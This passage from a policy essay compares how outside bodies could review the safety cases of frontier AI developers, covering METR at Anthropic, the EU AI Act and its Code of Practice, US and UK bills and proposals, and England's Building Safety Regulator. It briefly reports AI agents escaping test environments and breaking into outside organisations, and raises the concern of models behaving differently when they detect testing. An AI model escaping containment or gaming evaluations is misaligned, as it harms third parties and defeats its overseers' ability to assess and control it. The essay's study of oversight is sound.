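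It may also encourage candour. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but was won over by how much alarming information Anthropic chose to disclose in August. Greenblatt expects safety cases to leave out bad news like the eleven-month failure, so Anthropic's disclosure of it gives some support to his preference for risk reports.

Outside reviewers' access has improved too. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Evaluators inside the company can watch a model during training and talk to the staff who run the safeguards. This is much closer to an offshore inspection than to reading a report,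 and could catch a broken filter.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, which answers part of this criticism, but it can still end the arrangement.

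Funding is a further difficulty. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm whose main business includes helping companies adopt AI, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Railway companies usually pay their own assessors too, but only ones with outside recognition. AI evaluators have no such recognition, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both their independence and the state of their science.

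So far, METR has agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks METR reviewed in the pilot and in the August section on automated research were low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond to a review that concluded a model was too dangerous to release. Publishing such a review would embarrass the company, and employees and customers might object. But the chief executive could release the model anyway, and Anthropic could amend the policy, as it did five times between February and July 2026.

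## The European Union: a justification sent to the regulator that needs no acceptance

METR can criticise Anthropic's reports, but it has no power to take a model off the market. In the European Union, most developers of the most advanced models have agreed to send a written justification for each model to a regulator that has this power, the European Commission's AI Office. They do not have to wait for the office's answer before releasing the model.

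### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, security or society as a whole. Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk or require a safety case.

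The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Companies can follow the Code to show compliance with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

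### From framework to Model Report

The developer first writes a safety framework. For each systemic risk, it normally defines a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework describes the safeguards required at each tier, and the developer must justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

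The developer then assesses the model and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities the tests missed, improvements to the model after testing, and people getting around the safeguards.

Suppose a developer's tier for cyberattacks starts at a 20% success rate against a well-defended practice network, and its new model succeeds in 12% of attempts. Earlier tests of this kind gave results about 5 percentage points too low, and the developer expects better tools to add another 4 points after release. Adding this 9-point margin gives 21%, so the developer has to treat the model as having reached the tier and add the matching safeguards. If it had allowed only 2 points for better tools, the total would have been 19% and the model would have stayed below the tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate", but the developer chooses both the margin and the 20% threshold.

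The developer may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. The Code calls the developer's decision "systemic risk acceptance determination", so "acceptance" there means the developer's own conclusion about its model.

The developer explains that conclusion to the AI Office in a Model Report, the closest thing to a safety case in the EU's rules. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are in effect defeaters identified in advance. The developer must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

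The evidence includes the results of all relevant tests and, for each test, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must also supply any available reports from independent evaluators. The Code normally requires developers to use such evaluators, but it exempts those whose model is about as safe as one that already complies and those who cannot find a qualified evaluator.

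The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification but can leave out the test results, so the AI Office may have the justification without most of the evidence for the first three weeks after launch.

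The developer has to keep the report up to date, as with a safety case. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines the justification, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### What the AI Office can do with it

Article 91 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. The law firm CMS reported that a draft of the detailed rules also allowed the Commission to require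 access to the model's weights and the computers that host it. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate". A developer may offer safeguards of its own, which the Commission can make binding.

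The Act calls these orders "requests", but refusing one can lead to a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a company withholds information or gives misleading answers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet.

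The Commission's general power to order a developer to comply covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. On a plain reading, the Commission could fine a developer for an inadequate risk assessment, but would have to evaluate the model before ordering particular safeguards.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before enforcement began and did not change that date. It did postpone the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, to December 2027 for uses such as employment and education and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus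 also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, according to Soares, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed another 38, subject to the 2027 budget. For comparison, HSE's offshore division had 226 staff in 1992. The AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise, but their products change much faster than oil platforms do. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

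### The first four months of enforcement

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred first step. It keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

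Two incidents that summer posed a harder test. AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

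*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public record of it forcing a developer to open a model for evaluation, restricting a model or fining a developer under these rules.

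It is also unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't cover testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that view, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market.

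A rule that required acceptance only before public release would have the same gap. To close it, the rule would have to require acceptance earlier, before a developer gives a model access to tools or networks it could use to cause harm.

### Compared with prior acceptance

The table compares the Code with the British offshore rules.

| | Offshore installation in Britain | Systemic-risk model under the EU Code |
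|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptance criteria | The law and HSE's published principles | The developer, within the Code's general requirements |
| When the document is due | At least six months before production | By launch, with up to 15 business days' grace |
| Who decides whether to go ahead | HSE has to accept the case first | The developer |
| If the regulator does not respond | The installation cannot start | The model stays on the market |

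The EU has moved part of the burden of proof onto the developer by requiring it to justify its decision in writing. But once the model is on the market, the Commission has to evaluate it and find a serious and substantiated concern before ordering safeguards. Suppose the tests are evenly split on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and nobody knows which half to believe. Under an acceptance rule, that uncertainty would be a reason to hold the model back. In the EU, the developer can explain why it trusts the reassuring tests and release the model.

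Silence from the AI Office doesn't mean that it agrees. It may have read the report and found nothing wrong, or it may not have opened it. Users and investors can't easily tell which, and the developer may not know either.

An overworked offshore regulator holds up platforms, and the companies waiting for an answer will complain. If the AI Office is overworked, models are still released but go unexamined, which is much less noticeable. If a full report arrived three weeks after launch and the AI Office needed ten weeks to study it, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot, it would identify a serious flaw about thirteen weeks after launch. By then the developer might have released a newer model, and a recall would do little if the flawed model's weights were public.

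### Is it reasonable to let developers judge first?

The best argument for the EU's design is that a regulator can start using it before anyone has settled what an adequate safety case for AI looks like. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks. If the Commission had written detailed acceptance criteria into the Code in 2025, some would already be out of date. Under the Code, the Commission can collect reports from competing developers, compare their tiers and margins, and ask the most lenient developers to explain their choices, which an outside reviewer working for a single company cannot do.

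CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. Companies have a reason to sign because signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Useful models can also reach the public without waiting for a small office to clear a backlog of reviews.

The obvious criticism is that developers judge the safety of their own systems. A company under pressure to release can set a high risk threshold, choose a thin safety margin and conclude that the risk is acceptable before the regulator sees the report. It may also miss a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

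Outside evaluators and random samples give some protection. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and five samples per test will rarely reveal an uncommon problem. If the model does something alarming in 1% of runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, and developers must also send any runs that materially affect how they understand a risk. But the Office has to rely on developers to recognise and include those runs.

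Christoph warns that the system could produce paperwork that meets the legal requirement without giving regulators useful safety information. The AI Office can reduce this risk of "paper safety" by running its own tests on some models and checking the results against the reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems right given its size.

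The Commission must also be willing to act. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened "a very big price". The Commission can avoid a similar dispute over an AI model by not responding to a report. If the law required acceptance, the same pressure might lead the Commission to approve a weak case, but an official would have to sign the decision and might later have to defend it.

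## American and British proposals: who would have to prove what

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law that requires an outside body to accept a developer's safety case before a frontier model is released. Politicians, companies and campaigners in both countries have proposed other kinds of outside review. Under most of these proposals, a developer could release a model even if the evidence about its safety was inconclusive, and the government would have to show that the model was dangerous before it could intervene.

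### Two Senate bills

In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the US Senate. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later, but it is still a useful comparison because the office could have forbidden a release.

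The office would have designed an evaluation of how much a model added to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, compared with what a person could do without one. Before releasing a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to run the evaluation, submit the results and notify the office. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days. If it found that the developer had not reduced these risks enough, it could have prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

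A developer could have asked for a second review and appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit each time. Together with the first review, this could have taken about nine months, and the model might have been nearly out of date by then.

The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review, although the Secretary could have set timetables by regulation. It also did not cover what would happen if the office missed its deadline. An acceptance rule settles both points, because the developer may not release the model without a decision.

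The office could not have required tests for any other kind of risk. A developer would have had to show that its model gave little help to someone planning an attack, but not that the model was aligned.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers loss of control as well as misuse. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. They would have to hand over whatever the department asked for, including code and model weights, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require a system to pass the tests, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model with alarming results.

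### Licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act*, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license private reviewers called "independent verification organizations". Each of the largest developers would have to hire one to assess how it manages catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control.

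To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, the verifier lost its independence, or models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

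The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. The report would go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavourable findings from the department. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have 7 days to give its opinion of the response. If the verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within 7 days.

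This is much stronger than the reviews that Anthropic has arranged with METR, because the developer could not end the arrangement or limit the reviewer's access at will. But a developer could still release a new model before the verifier had assessed it, as long as it published its own report on the model by the time of release. If it released the model the day after a six-monthly assessment, the next regular one could be almost six months away, although the department could order an extra assessment.

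The developer could also reject the verifier's advice. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but none for rejecting its recommendations. The department's regulations would have to specify when corrective action becomes compulsory, so the effect of a negative report would depend heavily on how those regulations were written.

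The verifier would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker standard than ALARP. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, would meet the bill's standard. If a further safeguard cost $2 billion and halved the chance of disaster, it would cut the expected loss by $5 billion, so ALARP would require it, but the bill's standard would not. A developer that expected its model to transform the economy could use the same reasoning to justify a very high risk.

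Developers would choose their own verifiers, so a verifier would have a reason to please its clients, much as Railtrack had a reason to keep its customers. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest, and the department could order a new assessment to check an earlier one. Regular second assessments by a different verifier would be a good use of that power, because otherwise a lenient verifier might keep its licence until one of its clients' models caused serious harm.

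Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless someone could prove that wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might want the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad would remove a reason to be careful, which the threat of losing a licence would have to replace.

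Developers would have to hire a verifier only if, over three years, they had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. This would spare small companies the cost, but it would also exempt a new laboratory with $20 billion of investment and no customers, however capable its models. The requirement would start no earlier than a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client.

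Congress could turn this into something close to an acceptance rule by requiring a favourable opinion from the verifier before each release. The verifier would then need an argument about the particular model as well as a review of the company's general practices.

### State law and voluntary testing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also lets developers decide whether to release a model. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These duties give outsiders something to check, but developers don't have to persuade anyone that a model is safe before releasing it.

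The federal government also tested some models before release in 2026. Developers took part voluntarily, and the testers had no power to stop a release.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including any requirement to obtain approval before release because of catastrophic risk. California could not then require a regulator to accept a developer's safety case before release, even though the federal government would not require this either.

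The table compares the three bills with an acceptance rule.

| | 2024 Senate bill | 2025 Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | Results of a set evaluation | Whatever the department requests | The developer's records and access to its staff and systems | A safety case |
| Who reviews it | Department of Commerce | Department of Energy | A licensed private verifier | A regulator or other outside body |
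| Must release wait? | Not expressly | Only until the developer is taking part | No | Yes |
| Who has to prove what | The office must find risks insufficiently reduced | The developer must take part, but need not show safety | The government must find an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer must show that the model is safe enough |
| If the reviewer is late | No provision | A developer that has complied may release | The model stays available | The model stays off the market |
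| If the reviewer objects | Possible ban, with a second review and an appeal | No automatic ban | Recommendations, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent | No release until the developer repairs the case |

### The burden of proof

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The standard is lower than that phrase suggests, because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now or soon, but the catastrophe itself could be years away. A developer would no doubt argue for a narrower reading.

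The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, and could ask for a hearing afterwards. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

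Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

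Anthropic's draft also differs greatly from the company's own recommendation for the industry, under which third parties would decide whether developers' safety arguments were adequate. Anthropic may have been trying to write something Congress would pass.

All these powers depend on evidence of danger, which may be hard to find even when a model is dangerous. If a model behaves well in tests while detecting signs that it is being tested, a reviewer could refuse its safety case, but a government that had to prove danger would have almost no evidence to present in court.

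There are still good reasons to make the government prove its case. An official who can refuse a safety case without showing any danger could use that power against a company for political reasons, and the company might struggle to prove the motive. An acceptance rule would therefore need published criteria, written reasons and an appeal. It would also hold back harmless models. Suppose the evidence on 20 models is equally inconclusive, one of them would cause a disaster, and each of the other 19 would bring society £5 billion in benefits. Holding back all 20 would lose £95 billion in benefits, which would be worthwhile only if the disaster would do more harm than that.

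Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would differ between an ordinary update and a model far more capable than its predecessors. It would make sense to reserve the reversed burden of proof for models that could cause a very large disaster and leave the rest to ordinary law.

### British proposals

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed barring AI systems that lack a robust safety case. This comes closest to an acceptance rule, since a developer without a convincing argument could not proceed. The main question is who would judge whether a case was robust. The rule would resemble the EU's Code of Practice if the developer could decide, and the offshore regime if a regulator had to agree first.

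Under another proposal, made in 2025, a regulator would hold frontier developers to broad principles instead of detailed rules. A safety case would be a natural way for a developer to show that it had met those principles. Parliament would still have to decide whether developers could release their models while the regulator reviewed their safety cases.

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in how Britain manages AI risk. Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable, does not require evidence of safety before release, and has no power to restrict or halt deployment. Other gaps concern independent verification, controls on models that developers use internally, and safeguards for irreversible releases.

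In its summary, the committee does not ask for an accepted safety case by name or call for releases to wait until a regulator agrees. Filling these gaps would still supply most of what an acceptance regime needs. The committee wants the government, answering to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, whereas in the EU developers set their own risk thresholds. If Parliament also required safety evidence before release and gave a regulator the power to stop a model, it would only have to add that developers cannot release a model until the regulator approves it.

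The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty could cover harms that nobody had thought to include in a safety case. On its own, though, it would leave a court to decide, possibly after a disaster, whether a developer had done enough.

Two other groups in Parliament had called for new powers in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also considers testing by regulators before AI systems reach the market. A shutdown power would be useful if a model turned out to be dangerous,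 but it would not require the developer to show anything beforehand.

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release but cannot block their release. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin on the position in 2024, quotes the institute as refusing to call any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. An acceptance rule would require some public body to take that responsibility. In a Commons exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

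The British government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, with further regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run tests. It could cover a foreign developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on the developer's model. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad powers. The powers would help a regulator get evidence, but a developer would not need the regulator's agreement before releasing a model.

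On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he described verification as independent experts checking how well developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies. This is close to what METR's team now does at Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published.

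### Would Britain lose access to the best models?

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of frontier models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, reports his argument that a British law would be counterproductive if it cost the country access to the most advanced models, which come from the United States and then, after a delay, from China.

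This objection is serious because a developer whose safety case Britain refused could still sell the model elsewhere. Criminals abroad could then use it to attack British targets, while British companies could not use it to defend themselves. Smith notes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models. He also notes that researchers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. A British refusal would also do little to keep out foreign models with published weights, since anyone can download them.

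It is much less clear how often developers would stay away. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier AI safety, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and other differences between the two markets could explain some of that gap. But an acceptance rule would be stricter than the EU's rules, so it might cause more delays than these figures suggest.

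The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure covers AI as a whole, and losing one new model for a few months would cost far less.

Britain could make withdrawal less likely by accepting safety cases that developers have already written for other regulators, adding questions only where British conditions differ. Agreement with other countries would help more. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the government hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree common safeguards, and Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks finish.

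The access objection is much weaker in the United States, where most leading developers are based and have many of their customers. American critics can argue instead that a slow review would help China catch up. The senators behind the 2024 bill shared this concern and wrote that the government should address extreme risks while keeping the country's lead over foreign adversaries.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave a different view the day before Reynolds spoke. She said developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She included open-weight models, for which checks after release come too late. Business Quarter does not report her asking for a veto, although regulators in both industries can refuse approval. If giving evaluators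 access were normal practice for developers everywhere, Britain would get the evidence without having to threaten on its own to block a model.

### Speed and capture

While a developer waits for a review, people also go without the new model, including those who would have used it to find security flaws or develop medicines. A reviewer with too few staff would make the wait longer. Acceptance in stages could reduce the harm from this delay. For example, a regulator might let security teams at hospitals and power companies use a model under close supervision while the regulator considered the case for general release. This would fit Burnham's aim of concentrating powerful models among people who will use them well.

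Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control, is harder to prevent. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned of it when developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. An acceptance rule could give developers more to compete over. A large developer might press for lenient criteria, or for elaborate ones that smaller developers could not afford to meet.

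The pool of experts is also small, and people move between government and the companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, complained in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, was taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. ARIA does not regulate AI, but a safety regulator would recruit from many of the same circles.

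Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year and the AI Security Institute's funding at £80 million, a ratio of about 25,000 to 1. Much of that spending is unrelated to safety or lobbying, but companies with this much money can easily outbid a public body for staff.

Published decisions, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies, and funding that does not depend on any one developer would all help. Voluntary testing has the same problem, because the evaluator depends on the company for access.

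## The Building Safety Regulator and the problem of reviewer capacity

England has an approval regime for high-rise buildings whose reviewers could not keep up with the work. The government created it after the Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. According to a Lords debate in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026), the public inquiry found that construction regulation was fragmented and often let builders choose their own regulator, which gave regulators a commercial reason to go easy on them. The Building Safety Act 2022 made a single Building Safety Regulator, at first part of HSE, responsible for "higher-risk" buildings, roughly those that contain homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator also approves work on tall hospitals.

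### Two separate duties

A developer may not start work on a higher-risk building until the regulator has approved the application at a stage called gateway 2. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) explains that the regulator checks that the design meets the building regulations, the project team is competent and its management arrangements are adequate. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one. At gateway 3, it checks the finished work before anyone can use it.

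The other duty falls on whoever is responsible for an occupied building, who must write a safety case report explaining how they manage the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure. When the regulator calls a building in, they have 28 days to submit the report and apply for a Building Assessment Certificate. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Assessment Certificates for higher-risk buildings* warns that an assessment usually takes at least six months and that a certificate is only a "snapshot" of compliance on the day. The regulator aims to reassess each building every five years.

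Only the second duty involves a safety case, and only the first makes anyone wait. An acceptance rule for AI would combine the two.

Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* (2026) reports that the regulator had called in almost 2,000 buildings since April 2024, that assessments were taking twice as long as expected, and that it had refused 66% of certificate applications so far in 2026. Applicants often showed that they had procedures but not that the procedures were controlling the risks, which is the "paper safety" that HSE and Haddon-Cave criticised. In July 2026 the regulator announced that it would call in new buildings only where necessary while it redesigned the process.

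### A year's wait for a 12-week decision

Delays at gateway 2 attracted more attention because they stopped construction. In July 2025 the median decision took 51.5 weeks, according to Specification Online's *BSR sees overall approval rate rise following complex case resolutions* (2026). On 1 October, 152 applications for new buildings, covering 33,670 homes, and 253 applications to repair the outside of existing buildings were waiting (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data October 2025*, 2025).

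Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade who became the regulator's chair that summer, explained the delays to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee. He said the original process was designed in good faith but did not work (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). For each application, the regulator assembled a new team of a building inspector, a fire engineer, a structural engineer and others, mostly borrowed from councils and private firms. It allowed six of the 12 weeks for this. The members had other jobs with their own priorities, and the regulator could not direct them. Britain also had only about 450 top-grade inspectors outside senior management, and at first nobody below that grade could work on these applications.

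When Roe gave this evidence, the regulator was approving only about 30% of applications. Some applicants could not show how they had designed a building to avoid collapse. Others sent computer models that showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits. Catching such mistakes is the purpose of the review. But the regulator had not explained clearly what a good application should contain, and sometimes took six months to tell an applicant that a document was missing.

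In its December 2025 report, the committee called the delays unacceptable. It had heard evidence that the regulator was making the industry think harder about safe design. But the delays were a safety problem, because repairs to dangerous cladding needed approval too, and people living in the affected flats were waiting longer for that work.

Roe and Charlie Pugsley, the new chief executive, set up a central team to handle applications for new buildings. They also sent batches of other applications to large engineering firms, which returned initial assessments in a median of four weeks. The regulator still made the final decision on each one. It also wrote guidance with the industry, began meeting developers weekly, and started telling applicants within a week if anything was missing from their applications. It planned to let construction begin before developers had settled details that don't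 affect safety. Early in 2026 the government moved the regulator out of HSE.

The table compares two 12-week periods. The April to June figures come from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), and those for the period to 1 November come from its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time, June → November | Approval rate, June → November | Cases in progress, June → November |
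|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 22 → 20 weeks | 89% → 95% | 138 → 183 |
| External repairs | 8 weeks | 35 → 32 weeks | 85% → 93% | 342 → 292 |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 28 → 30 weeks | 73% → 91% | 952 → 1,116 |

New buildings now get a decision in less than half the time they took in 2025, partly because the regulator put them first, but the median is still well over the limit. Decisions on internal refurbishments got slightly slower between June and November, and the total number of live applications rose from 1,505 to 1,687.

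The approval rates also leave out applications that the regulator ruled invalid or the applicant withdrew. Between April and June, the regulator decided 237 applications for internal refurbishments, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. It approved 73% of those it decided, which is about 32% of all 536.

Roe told the Lords that approvals had risen because applications had improved, not because the regulator had "gone soft". That is plausible, given how little guidance applicants had before, but the figures alone can't confirm it. A better test would be whether the finished buildings pass gateway 3, but no new building that went through gateway 2 has reached that stage yet. Faster approval has also not ended the housing shortage. By November, developers had yet to start on 24,833 approved homes, slightly more than the number under construction.

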